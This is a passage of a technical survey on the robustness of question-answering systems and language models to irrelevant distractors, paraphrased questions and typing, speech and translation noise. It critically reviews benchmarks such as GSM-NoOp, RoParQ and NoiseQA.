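The "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract corresponds to Phi-3-mini's percentage-point drop from 83.7 on the original GSM8K, so a small part of it comes from the new names and numbers rather than the distracting sentence. Gemma 2B, which answered few questions correctly to begin with, fell only from 8.2 to 4.7.

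Solved examples helped much less here than in GSM-IC. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight worked versions of the same problem, with different numbers and without the useless clause. The scores of the models they highlight stayed within the usual variation, although some weaker models improved a good deal. Eight examples from other problems, each with a useless clause that was not used in the solution, left Llama 3 8B's score about the same and made Phi-3's slightly worse. The prompt did not include an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, which had improved results in GSM-IC with the least effort.

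Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They also suggest a narrower cause, that the training problems contained only information needed for the solution. A model trained on such problems would probably learn to use every number, and "five were smaller" resembles the many school problems in which five items are rotten or lost. This explains the kiwi error without any claim about reasoning in general. It also fits the result for o1-preview, which kept most of its accuracy and scored 77.4%, a result that would be hard to explain if the model were completely unable to reason formally.

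### Reasoning models since 2025

All the GSM-NoOp scores are for models from 2024 or earlier. Later work has mostly examined models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and has varied the distractors more systematically.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) keeps a four-step deduction fixed and surrounds it with a growing number of irrelevant rules. Most of the open-weight models stayed stable with up to 32 irrelevant rules, and several, including gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3.5 9B, still answered everything correctly with 128. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, dropped to 65% at 64 rules, while some ordinary instruction-tuned models stayed reliable, so training for reasoning did not protect every model. Adding many irrelevant rules did less damage than the 2017 results might suggest.

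*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as distractors become more similar to the question, reasoning models become less accurate and their reasoning gets longer. Longer distractors do not lengthen the output, which suggests that the models use the extra reasoning to process similar material as if it were informative. AddSent and GSM-IC had shown the same dependence on similarity in much weaker systems. Longer reasoning evidently does not remove this dependence, and in *Lost in the Noise* it often went with worse answers when distractors were present.

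Retraining now looks more promising than it did for BiDAF. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generate grade-school problems from graphs of quantities and insert a controlled amount of irrelevant material. These distractors affected both the reasoning path and the arithmetic. Training with strong distractors improved performance on problems like those in training and also on unfamiliar ones, where Jia and Liang's retrained system had failed. Searching over alternative next steps, with a second model scoring each step, further improved performance on the unfamiliar problems. For reinforcement learning, *Lost in the Noise* compares rewarding only the final answer with a scheme called RARE. Under RARE, distracted chains of reasoning became steadily less common during training, and final accuracy was higher.

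### When the distractor could be relevant

Every test in this family assumes that the added text does not contradict the gold answer. This is fairly easy to ensure for a SQuAD passage, because adding a fact about NBC does not change the fact about ABC. But the new sentence can supply a second acceptable answer, as "Islamic" did, or as AddDoc's copy would have done if it had kept its old title.

Adding a distractor without changing the correct answer is harder in a word problem, because the answer isn't written in the text. The reader has to work it out and decide which statements belong in the calculation. An added clause can therefore be consistent with the gold answer and still suggest a different calculation. The more closely a distractor resembles the question, the more effective it is, but the more likely a sensible person is to think it matters.

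In one GSM-NoOp item from Mirzadeh and colleagues, a café sells sourdough loaves at $9 and muffins at $3. Someone buys ten of each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Mirzadeh and colleagues regard the donation as irrelevant, so their answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items first and compared seven loaves with eight muffins, which gives $63 − $24 = $39.

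The better answer is $60, because donating bread does not change its price. But the donation appears in an "if" clause attached to the question, and in ordinary English such a clause states a condition that the answer should take into account. A reader who assumes the clause is there for a reason will look for a quantity that it changes, most naturally the cost of what the buyer keeps, which o1-mini's solution explicitly calculates. The answer of $39 therefore comes from a reasonable misreading of a badly phrased question, which is a different kind of mistake from subtracting small kiwis.

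Another printed item has nearly the same form but is unambiguous. It lists the current prices of some school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer key gives $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. The word "now" rules out using last year's prices, so the key is correct.

Three examples are too few to tell how many GSM-NoOp items resemble the sourdough one. If a model took the unintended reading on every disputable item and made no other new mistakes, such items would have to make up about 15% of the set to account for o1-preview's whole drop. For Phi-3-mini the figure is more than 60%, which is not credible. Disputable items therefore cannot plausibly explain the collapse of the small models, but they could explain the more modest drop of the strongest one. Measuring human accuracy on the same items, as Jia and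 Liang did for theirs, would help settle how much of that smaller drop is real.

The opposite problem arises when a supposed distractor helps. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and the model's top continuations were "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian was placed before it, the top continuations became "Spanish" and related words. The fact about Russia does not contain the answer and would be a compatible distractor by AddSent's standard, but it shows what sort of answer the speaker wants. Unrelated facts and random words slightly lowered the score of the correct word in all but one of the models tested.

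Yang and colleagues' graphs offer one way to define "irrelevant" before writing the text. In a graph of quantities, a quantity is irrelevant if no path leads from it to the one in the question, and a program can check this for every item. But this guarantees irrelevance only in the graph, not in the sentences the model reads. A generator that attached an irrelevant quantity to the question with the word "if" would recreate the sourdough problem.

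## Rewording the question or the passage

Unlike a test that adds a distracting sentence, a paraphrase test changes the original wording but keeps the information. For example, "Who designed the Velden Bridge?" might become "Who was the designer of the Velden Bridge?" The answer is still "Ada Kessler", so a system that gives a different answer is oversensitive. Jia and Liang avoided this test in 2017, but better translation systems and then language models have since made rewording easier. Testers still have to find and remove versions that change the meaning.

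### Making paraphrases and checking their meaning

The simplest method is a hand-written replacement rule, such as turning "What is" into "What's". The person who writes the rule checks the reworded text and drops the rule if the text sounds wrong. Good rules are hard to think of, though. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) asked 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten meaning-preserving rules for a system that answers questions about pictures. On average, their rules made only 3.0% of the system's correct answers wrong.

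Back-translation needs no rules. A program translates a sentence into another language and back again, which usually changes some of the words. Ribeiro and colleagues used Portuguese and French, and they took their filter from the translation models as well. If $P(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the round trip turns the original $x$ into $x'$, the similarity score is

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

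The division corrects for sentences with many good paraphrases, each of which gets only a small share of the probability. Crowdworkers judged a sample of rewordings, and a threshold of 0.0008 best separated the good ones from the bad. A rewording can therefore pass even if it is 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence.

A third method is to train a network on pairs of questions that mean the same thing. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, used about 630,000 training examples from two question-and-answer websites. Their network takes a question and a suggested word or phrase, and generates a new question that uses the suggestion. The suggestions come from PPDB, a large database of automatically collected paraphrases. A separate network scores how similar the two questions are, and Gan and Ng kept only rewordings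 that scored above 0.95. Even after this filter, human raters accepted only 78.1% of the rewordings as equivalent, so Gan and Ng used a rewording only if two crowdworkers both judged it equivalent to the original.

A tester can ask a language model for a paraphrase. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) told two commercial models to keep "the meaning exactly the same" while "using different wording". Some testers also have a second language model compare each paraphrase with the original and reject it if the meaning differs.

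Researchers can also look for questions that people have already worded in different ways. Alting von Geusau and Bloem found pairs of similar questions within SQuAD itself for *Evaluating the Robustness of Question-Answering Models to Paraphrased Questions*. Paying people to reword questions is the most expensive option. Shah, Chen and colleagues collected three human rewordings for each of 40,000 questions about images in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*.

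### Light rewording

When a back-translated question changed a system's answer, Ribeiro and colleagues turned the rewording into a general rule, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun. They kept a rule if they expected at least 90% of the questions it produced to pass the similarity filter. From these rules they chose a small set that made as many correct answers wrong as possible, avoiding rules that affected the same answers.

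Each rule listed in the paper made BiDAF give wrong answers to between 1% and 3% of the SQuAD questions it had answered correctly. Starting a question with "So what" instead of "What" had this effect on 2% of them, and doubling the question mark on 3%. For example, adding a second question mark to "How long is the Rhine?" changed the answer from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000". One of the reported failures is doubtful. When "What is" became "What's", the system answered "keta" instead of "chum salmon", but keta is another name for chum salmon.

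The 90% filter was less reliable than it sounds. The same 26 experts also judged 20 discovered rules for the picture system, and on average they accepted only 8.7 as meaning-preserving. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?" The accepted rules broke 14.2% of the system's correct answers, compared with 3.0% for the rules the experts had written themselves. The experts did not judge the SQuAD rules, although simple changes such as a contraction or a second question mark have little need of expert review.

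Gan and Ng's first test set has 1,062 lightly reworded SQuAD questions, at most one for each original. They did not consult any question-answering system while making it. The F1 scores fell by 2 to 3 points:

| System | Original questions | Lightly reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 3.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 2.0 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 3.3 |

This weakness is real but small, lowering scores by about a tenth as much as a random AddSent sentence did for the systems of 2017.

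Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) reported higher figures in *DuReader_robust*, a Chinese dataset built from real queries to the Baidu search engine. To find rewordings, they searched Baidu's logs for queries with the same meaning, and crowdworkers discarded the false matches. In one pair, "Which is more expensive, clear amber or opaque amber?" became "Which has the higher price, opaque amber or clear amber?", and BERT changed its answer from opaque to clear. Across about 1,200 reworded questions, BERT changed 22.7% of its predictions, ERNIE (a Baidu model) changed 19.9% and RoBERTa changed 16.4%.

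These figures count every change in the predicted text, including wrong answers that became right and answers that only gained or lost a word, so they are not comparable with a 3-point drop in F1. Tang and colleagues also chose half of the questions because the new wording had changed the prediction of a model based on ERNIE or RoBERTa, so the set contains more failures than a random sample of rewordings would.

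Even with that selection, the two models' rates add up to only 36.3%. If the same trained networks had both selected the questions and taken the test, then on half of the questions at least one of them would have changed its answer, and the rates would add up to at least 50%. The tested networks were probably separately trained versions of the same models, in which case many of the selected failures disappeared with retraining. An oversensitive answer can be specific to one trained network, much as AddAny's strings of words were.

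ERNIE changed its answer more often when the rewording was heavier. Tang and colleagues sorted 100 of the pairs by type of rewording, and ERNIE changed its answer on 1 of 8 pairs with reordered words, 6 of 35 with synonyms, 7 of 30 with content words added or removed, and 7 of 23 that mixed several types. Adding or removing content words is also the type of rewording most likely to change the meaning.

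### Rewording that changes word overlap

Gan and Ng's second test set has only 56 questions, but models' scores fell much further on it than on the first. BERT lost 26.1 points of F1, DrQA 32.1 and BiDAF 43.3. They rewrote each question by hand, using words from the passage that appear near a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one.

One passage says that 826 instalments of Doctor Who "have been televised since 1963", and later that the series was filmed for HDTV starting with a special in 2009. The correct answer to the original question, "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", is 2009. When Gan and Ng reworded the question as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the model's prediction changed to 1963.

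The original question shares two words with the clause about 1963, "Doctor" and "Who". The new one shares five, because it adds "since", "been" and "televised". Both questions share only "in" and "HDTV" with the clause about 2009. A system that looks for the part of the passage most similar to the question is therefore more likely to choose the wrong year for the new question.

The light set rewords questions without regard to where the new words occur in the passage, so it tests whether a system can handle a new phrasing. The second set also changes which words the question shares with the passage, so it also tests whether shared words lead a system to the wrong part of the passage. AddSent exploits the same weakness, but it puts the misleading words in the passage, while Gan and Ng put them in the question. A large drop on the second set's 56 questions is therefore weak evidence of how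 a system handles paraphrase in general. To separate the two effects, a tester would need a third version of each question, reworded just as heavily but with words that appear nowhere in the passage.

The remedies for the two sets also differ. To improve results on the light set, Gan and Ng added 25,000 training questions reworded with PPDB suggestions, which raised BERT's F1 by 1.0. For the second set, they made new training questions using words found near wrong answers, and BERT gained 10.7 points. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) describes a later defence for BERT that gained 1.0 points on the light set, 4.2 on the second set and 4.1 on AddSent. The last two gains fit the idea of a shared weakness but are weak evidence for it, because a system that has lost only 3 points on the light set can regain little there.

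There are also only 56 questions. BERT's exact match score fell from 82.1% to 57.1%, a net loss of 14 correct answers. That loss is too large to be chance, but the size of the drop is uncertain, and it depends on how hard Gan and Ng tried to mislead the model.

### Rewording the passage

Passages are harder to reword than questions because they are longer and, in extractive question answering, must still contain the answer word for word. In *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023) back-translated SQuAD passages sentence by sentence, using twelve intermediate languages. They kept a question only if all its gold answers still appeared in the new passage. RoBERTa's F1 fell by 1.6% (relative) with Spanish and by 20.1% with Hindi.

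Wu and colleagues checked whether these drops reflected real failures. They sampled 247 cases in which RoBERTa had been right on the original passage and wrong on the new one, and asked people to answer the questions from the new passage alone. The human answer counted as correct in only 66 cases. In 13 of those, RoBERTa's answer was reasonable too, such as "on the equator" for "Where is Kenya located?", where the gold answer is "Africa". That left 53 genuine failures, or 21% of the sample. This count is somewhat uncertain, because the first two annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If the share is similar for every language, the 2% drops with Spanish, German or Dutch are mostly due to bad translations.

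One of their published failures shows how a rewording can keep the answer but make the question harder. The original passage says that Harvard's president Joseph Willard "died a year later, in 1804". In the new version he "died a year later" than a colleague who died in 1803, and 1804 is now the year of the struggle over their successors. The answer to "In what year did Harvard President Joseph Willard die?" is still 1804, so the edit is label-preserving, but the reader now has to calculate the date by adding one to 1803 instead of reading it directly. RoBERTa answered 1803.

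For the final test set, GPT-3.5 was used instead to identify genuine failures, which left 158 questions. F1 fell by a relative 85% for RoBERTa, whose errors had determined the selection, and by 42 to 50% for five other models. Because the test set is a collection of failures, a model that resembles RoBERTa will do badly on it even if it handles most paraphrases well.

The test's validity is also a problem, because GPT-3.5 chose some unsuitable questions. Wu and colleagues give the precision of its choices as 0.69 in their main text and 0.41 in a comparison of prompts. DeBERTa, the strongest of the other models on the original passages, fell from 93.6 to 49.7. Unsuitable questions could account for up to 29 points of that 44-point drop if the precision was 0.69, and for all of it if the precision was 0.41.

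### Paraphrases written by language models

RoParQ applies the test to multiple-choice questions without a passage. Choi took the questions from MMLU (exam questions), ARC (school science), CommonsenseQA, and MathQA (math word problems). Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded every question, so each question has three versions, including the original.

Before that, Choi filtered out most of the questions. A question had to make sense without a passage, contain no blanks to fill in, end in a question mark, and have at least ten words and at most three sentences. Of 99,841 MMLU questions, 3,899 passed. These rules exclude the questions that are hardest to reword safely, but they also exclude much of what people ask, such as "Who designed the Velden Bridge?", which has only five words.

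In a second selection step, Llama 3.1 8B answered each version of a question with the options in eight random orders. A version counted as solved only if all eight answers were correct, and a question entered the benchmark if one or two of its three versions were solved, so a single wrong answer could be enough to include it. About a third of the remaining questions qualified. RoParQ, like the DuReader set, therefore contains questions that at least one model is known to answer inconsistently.

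Choi measures consistency with a score called XParaCon. For each question, it takes the standard deviation of the model's accuracy over the three versions. It then averages these values over all questions and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{SD}_i\right)$$

A higher score means more consistent answers, and each extra point means half the standard deviation. On general knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43 (an average standard deviation of 0.09) and Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.19 (0.22). Llama's score is lower partly because the test questions were chosen based on how inconsistently it answered them.

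XParaCon does not measure whether the consistent answers are right. On the mathematical questions, Mistral 7B was correct 34% of the time but scored 2.73, well above Llama 3.1 8B, which was correct 74% of the time and scored 1.92. When Choi trained Llama to restate each question and check that its answer stayed the same, its XParaCon on mathematics rose from 1.92 to 2.32, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. On general knowledge, both improved.

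*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to reword questions in ways that cause errors. The model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, writes several rewordings of a question. A judge model (DeepSeek-V3) grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds that earn higher rewards more likely. In the first training stage, a rewording earns rewards for keeping the question's meaning and for differing from the other rewordings. In the second, it earns a reward only if it also makes a question-answering model give a wrong or inexact answer. In both stages, the reward is zero if the judge finds that the meaning has changed.

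The training used one target model and one dataset, but the rewordings also worked on other models and datasets. Yu and colleagues tested each model on questions it had already answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a collection of one-fact questions, rewording each question once made Qwen2.5 3B fail on 40.1% of them and GPT-5 on 9.9%.

The prompt instructs the generator to use "confusing stylistic patterns" and suggests double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so the rewordings are unlike those of an ordinary user. The prompt alone may account for much of the effect. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the trained generator made Qwen2.5 7B fail on 45.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3, with the same prompt and no special training, reached 50.8%.

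Part of that difference arises because Yu and colleagues count a rewording that fails the meaning check as a non-failure instead of excluding it, which makes a generator that often changes the meaning look less effective. The trained generator's rewordings passed the check 87.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3's passed 97.7% of the time. Dividing each generator's failure rate by its pass rate gives roughly 52% failures among valid rewordings for both. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model reaches about 47%, so training mainly increased the share of valid rewordings and made the valid ones only slightly more likely to cause a failure.

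### Failing on one paraphrase and failing on any of five

For questions a model originally answered correctly, Yu and colleagues report the share it gets wrong under a single rewording and the share it gets wrong under at least one of five. The second share is always at least as high as the first, and the gap is smaller when the same questions fail under different rewordings.

The error rate on one paraphrase per question does not determine the five-paraphrase rate, the share of questions that fail on at least one of five paraphrases. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, each question is reworded five times, and each of the five sets of 100 rewordings causes 10 errors. If the same 10 questions fail every time, the five-paraphrase rate is 10%. If every rewording has an independent 10% chance of failing, a question is answered correctly in all five versions with probability $0.9^5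 \approx 0.59$, so the expected rate is 41%. If no question fails twice, the rate is 50%.

The table makes this comparison for SimpleQuestions. Its last column applies the formula $1-(1-p)^5$ to the one-paraphrase rate $p$.

| Model | One paraphrase (%) | Any of five, observed (%) | Any of five, if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9 | 26.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 34.6 | 71.2 | 88.1 |
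| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 92.1 |

All three models fail repeatedly on some questions and hardly ever on others. This pattern is strongest for DeepSeek-V3, where four further rewordings add only 12 points. As a result, DeepSeek-V3 does worse than Qwen2.5 32B on one rewording but much better on five.

The first rate measures how often a differently worded question will get a wrong answer. The second is useful for finding questions on which a model is unreliable, but it rises as the tester adds rewordings, so rates for five and eight rewordings are not comparable. Using five rewordings also gives the meaning check five chances to go wrong. In a small sample from TruthfulQA, human raters accepted 83% of the rewordings, while the judge accepted 87% of the whole set. If the judge wrongly passed 4% of rewordings, about 18% of questions ($1 - 0.96^5$) would have at least one invalid rewording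 counted as valid. GPT-5's five-paraphrase rate on TruthfulQA is 14.6%, so errors of this size could account for much of the result for the strongest models.

Both rates leave out repairs, where rewording turns a wrong answer into a right one, because Yu and colleagues test only questions that the model first answered correctly. Many of those answers were probably right by a narrow margin, especially for a model like Qwen2.5 3B, which answered only 21% of SimpleQuestions correctly. In a separate experiment, Qwen3 8B answered eight rewordings of each SimpleQuestions item. It answered 21% of the individual rewordings correctly, but got at least one rewording right for 38% of the questions. A model this weak can therefore often answer a question in one wording that it missed in another.

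### When a question has more than one reading

All these tests assume that questions with the same meaning have the same gold answer. This is usually true, but it depends on the original question having one clear meaning. Gan and Ng asked their raters whether both questions had the same meaning and equated this with whether they should yield the same answer, but these criteria differ when a question is ambiguous.

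Suppose the question about the bridge is "When was the Velden Bridge built?" and the gold answer is 1931, the year it opened. A rater who sees only the two questions might accept "In what year did construction of the Velden Bridge begin?" as a paraphrase, because the original can be read that way. But the gold answer is based on the other reading. If the model answers the reworded question with an earlier year, or declines to answer because the passage mentions only the opening, the test counts the response as a failure of robustness.

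Rewording is more likely to change the meaning of a short question, which has fewer words to show which reading is intended. Choi sets a ten-word minimum because short questions tend to be underspecified and even minor rewording can change their content. The rule is crude, because a long question can be ambiguous and a short one, such as "What is the capital of France?", can be clear. Yu and colleagues set no minimum, and questions about a single fact are often short. Their judge compares the original and reworded questions without seeing the gold answer, so it cannot detect a rewording that no longer matches the reading behind that answer.

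Showing the answer to the paraphraser would prevent many of these errors. Choi gave Gemini and Claude the options and the correct answer along with each question. But a paraphraser that has the answer can also make the question point to it more clearly.

### When the paraphrase is easier than the original

A language model asked to reword a question tends to improve it by correcting the grammar, replacing odd phrases with common ones, and putting the question in a standard form. People wrote many benchmark questions quickly and clumsily, so the new version may be clearer than the old one and closer to the polished text on which language models train. The measured change in accuracy therefore combines the harm from unfamiliar wording with the benefit from clearer wording. If the two nearly cancel, the tester may conclude that the tested model is robust to paraphrase.

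Choi's data show how the author of a paraphrase can affect the result. These are Llama 3.1 8B's accuracies during the selection of questions:

| | Original (%) | Gemini's wording (%) | Claude's wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics | 59.7 | 53.8 | 58.2 |

On general knowledge, Claude's versions were slightly easier than the originals and Gemini's slightly harder. The differences are small, and Claude's versions may have been easier because they were clearer or because they hinted at the answer. On mathematics, both sets were harder, perhaps because the new wording was less familiar or because the paraphraser had introduced errors into the problem. Choi takes the similar accuracies as a sign that the paraphrases are good, but a mixture of clearer and faulty rewordings could also produce them.

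XParaCon measures the spread for each question separately, so gains on some questions cannot cancel losses on others. But it counts a gain from clearer wording as inconsistency. The two models that wrote the paraphrases were also among those tested. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote one of the three versions of every question and was the most consistent model on both halves of RoParQ. It may be more consistent in general, or its own phrasing may be easier for it to answer.

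Hallucination-R1, by contrast, is prompted to use confusing language. Changing only the paraphraser more than halved Qwen3 8B's score on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Qwen3 8B answered all the valid rewordings correctly for 9.2% of questions when it had written the rewordings itself, and for 3.8% when Hallucination-R1 had written them. Qwen3 8B's own rewordings were easier because they are often close to copies of the original questions.

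As a control, researchers could have the same language model reword each question twice and compare accuracy on the two rewordings, leaving out the original. Both rewordings would have the same polish, so the difference in accuracy would come from the wording. Human rewordings like those of Shah and colleagues and the search queries that Tang and colleagues collected avoid a model's style altogether, but they cost more or require access to a search engine's logs.

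## Typing errors and other surface noise

Paraphrase tests reword a question on purpose, while surface noise is accidental damage to the wording the user intended. It occurs before the question reaches the system, when the user hits a wrong key or a speech recogniser or translation program makes a mistake. The tester keeps the original gold answer, assuming that a reader can work out the original text. This assumption is fairly safe for a misspelt long word but poor for a number.

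### The edits and the tokens they produce

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) shows how several kinds of noise change the SQuAD question "What has a Lama determined to do?" The table below uses the same question. The misspelling "determied" and the speech and translation rows come from the paper, and the other edits are invented.

The last column shows the changed part as a language model might receive it. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into fragments. Each model family has its own list, so this table uses a toy list containing the correctly spelt words in the table, the fragments "deter", "ter", "mine" and "ed", and every letter of the alphabet. The tokenizer ignores capitals and works from left to right, always taking the longest match.

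| Edit | Question after the edit | Tokens for the changed part |
|---|---|---|
| None | What has a Lama determined to do? | determined |
| Letter deleted | What has a Lama determied to do? | deter · m · i · ed |
| Adjacent letters swapped | What has a Lama edtermined to do? | ed · ter · mine · d |
| Neighbouring key hit | What has a Lama dwtermined to do? | d · w · ter · mine · d |
| Word split | What has a Lama deter mined to do? | deter · mine · d |
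| Words merged | What has a Lama determinedto do? | determined · to |
| Synonym inserted | What has a Lama decided determined to do? | decided · determined |
| Spoken, then transcribed | what has a llama determined to do | llama |
| Machine-translated into German and back | What has a Lama decided to do? | decided |
| Translated by a person, then by machine back into English | What is a llama determined to do? | is, llama |

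One wrong letter splits a familiar token into four or five fragments, and the model can recover the word only if it learned from its training text what such fragments stand for. Merging words does no harm in this toy version, but it would matter with the many real tokenizers that have separate tokens for words that follow a space.

Speech and translation errors look much cleaner than typing errors. If a speech recogniser writes "llama" for "lama", a spellchecker will not flag the mistake and the tokens will not look unusual, because "llama" is a common, correctly spelt word. The mistake can be detected only from context, such as the rest of the question or a passage about Tibetan monks.

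### How much noise

A tester can limit the number of edits in each word, the share of words edited, or the edit distance. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the original gives the character error rate. The same calculation with whole words gives the word error rate.

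The same edit can look small under one of these limits and large under another. Ravichander and colleagues' keyboard generator turned the Lama question into "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?", which changed 9% of the characters (three of 33) but 43% of the words (three of seven). The generator edits each word with a probability of 25%, so by chance it leaves about 13% of seven-word questions unchanged and alters three or more words in about 24%.

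The Python library nlpaug is now a common source of such noise. By default, its keyboard edit changes 30% of the words and 30% of the characters in each chosen word, with a minimum of one and a maximum of ten in both cases. The library rounds up, so it edits three words in a seven-word question. It skips words of fewer than four characters, which leaves only three words in the Lama question, and all of them can be edited. With two wrong letters each in "What" and "Lama" and three in "determined", the question could become "Wjst has a Lsmz dwtermknrd to do?"

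In a 150-word passage, 30% would be 45 words, but the maximum reduces this to ten. The same default setting therefore damages 43% of the seven-word question and 7% of the passage. The passage can also lose more words without losing the information needed to answer, because it may repeat an important name and most of its sentences are irrelevant to the question. In the question, each piece of information appears only once.

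Removing the maximum creates a different problem in extractive question answering, because noise can destroy the gold span. If each word has a 30% chance of an edit, this happens to a two-word answer about half the time ($1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$). With ten edits spread at random over 150 words, the chance is about 13%.

Other packages have different defaults. Langcheck, which is built on nlpaug, lowers the character rate to 10% but removes both maximums, so the 150-word passage would get 45 edited words instead of ten. Textflint's word replacement starts from 10% of words. Textacy does not insert synonyms into very short sentences, "to avoid clobbering meaning", according to a comment in its code. Readers therefore cannot tell how much noise was added if a paper reports only "default typo noise at 30%".

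### Character noise that nobody can see

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, compared noise at the character, word and sentence levels. They edited passages from SQuAD and from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, but left the answers unchanged. They either replaced 25% of the characters with Unicode symbols that look the same, replaced 25% of the words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, or paraphrased sentences that did not contain the answer.

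The character edit is the closest text equivalent of the invisible image changes that started this line of work. People could not tell the edited passages from the originals, yet these passages caused the most errors in models trained on clean text. Word replacement caused fewer errors, and paraphrase caused the fewest. The methods ranked differently on how well they preserved meaning. In a sample of 100 SQuAD passages, people judged that paraphrase preserved the meaning 83% of the time and word replacement only 65%. For example, word replacement turned "microscopic conservative forces" into "insects conservative troops".

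The most harmful edit, which replaced letters with look-alike symbols, made no difference to a human reader. Part of the gap between the two edits must come from the 25% rate, which applied to characters in one and to words in the other. If each character has a 25% chance of being altered, a five-letter word has a 76% chance of containing at least one altered character ($1 - 0.75^5$), so the character edit damaged perhaps three quarters of such words and the word edit a quarter. The failure is also easy to repair, since a program could convert most look-alike symbols back to ordinary letters before the text reaches the model. Training on edited passages helped too, and editing half the training passages worked about as well as editing all of them.

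### NoiseQA: generated noise and real noise

Ravichander and colleagues took 1,190 SQuAD questions that had professional translations into ten languages and made a synthetic and a natural version of each kind of noise, editing only the questions. They tested BiDAF, BiDAF with stronger word vectors (ELMo), BERT and RoBERTa. The systems' mean F1 on clean questions was 79.1, and the table gives the mean loss.

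| Noise | Synthetic version | Natural version | Loss, synthetic | Loss, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | One neighbouring key in about 25% of words | Three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Speech | Computer voice, then speech recognition | Three people read the questions aloud, then speech recognition | 5.3 | 13.9 |
| Translation | English to German and back, by machine | Professional German translation, then machine translation into English | 4.6 | 4.1 |

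The generator overstated the harm from typing errors, mainly because it damaged more words than people did. People damaged only about 9% of words. If the loss were proportional to the share of damaged words, the synthetic result would imply a loss of 4.0 points at that rate, much closer to the observed 2.4. The generator understated the harm from speech because the computer voice was too easy to understand. The recogniser got 17% of words wrong with the computer voice, compared with 31% with human readers.

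BiDAF represents words partly through their letters, but this did not protect it from typing errors. It lost 14.2 points under synthetic keyboard noise, compared with 11.0 for BERT. The drop also depended on which words were damaged. In another run, damaging every noun and adjective lowered BERT's score by 11.7 points, while damaging every conjunction, pronoun and article lowered it by 6.7.

Some of the damage from speech noise came from missing punctuation rather than misheard words, since speech recognisers often leave punctuation out. When Ravichander and colleagues deleted only the punctuation from the original questions, BERT lost 5.1 points. Natural speech noise lowered BERT's score by 17.5 points, and adding a question mark to the end of each transcript recovered 6.5 of them.

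Some of the transcripts may also not be valid test questions. In one, a question about how many Panthers defence players made the Pro Bowl became a question about "Santa's defense players". Ravichander and colleagues read 50 questions that BERT had answered correctly before the speech step and wrongly after it. In 28% the transcript was meaningless, in 12% the recogniser had made up words, and in 10% it had lost a name. In about half the sample, then, BERT could hardly have known what the speaker had asked.

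Translation from Hindi had similar problems. Of 100 questions that BERT got wrong only after translation, a native speaker judged that 30 still had the original answer. In 31 the type of question had changed, and in 10 the roles had swapped, so that "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" became a question about which market had replaced the Grainger Market. All 100 are failures of the product for the person asking, which is what NoiseQA set out to measure, but only the 30 are clear failures of BERT's own robustness.

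Despite the wrong sizes, the synthetic noise ranked the four systems in the same order as the natural noise. This was a lenient test, however, because the systems differed so much in strength. The comparison of BERT and RoBERTa is more informative, because BERT was 0.2 points ahead on clean questions but RoBERTa was ahead under every kind of noise, synthetic or natural. Training on the synthetic noise also helped BERT with natural noise.

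### Are language models robust to typing errors?

In *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) concluded that large language models are quite robust to common errors. They applied one to five kinds of edit to each text, using nlpaug's rate of 30% and its maximum of ten words. The texts were film reviews and two collections of English learners' writing, BEA-19 and JFLEG.

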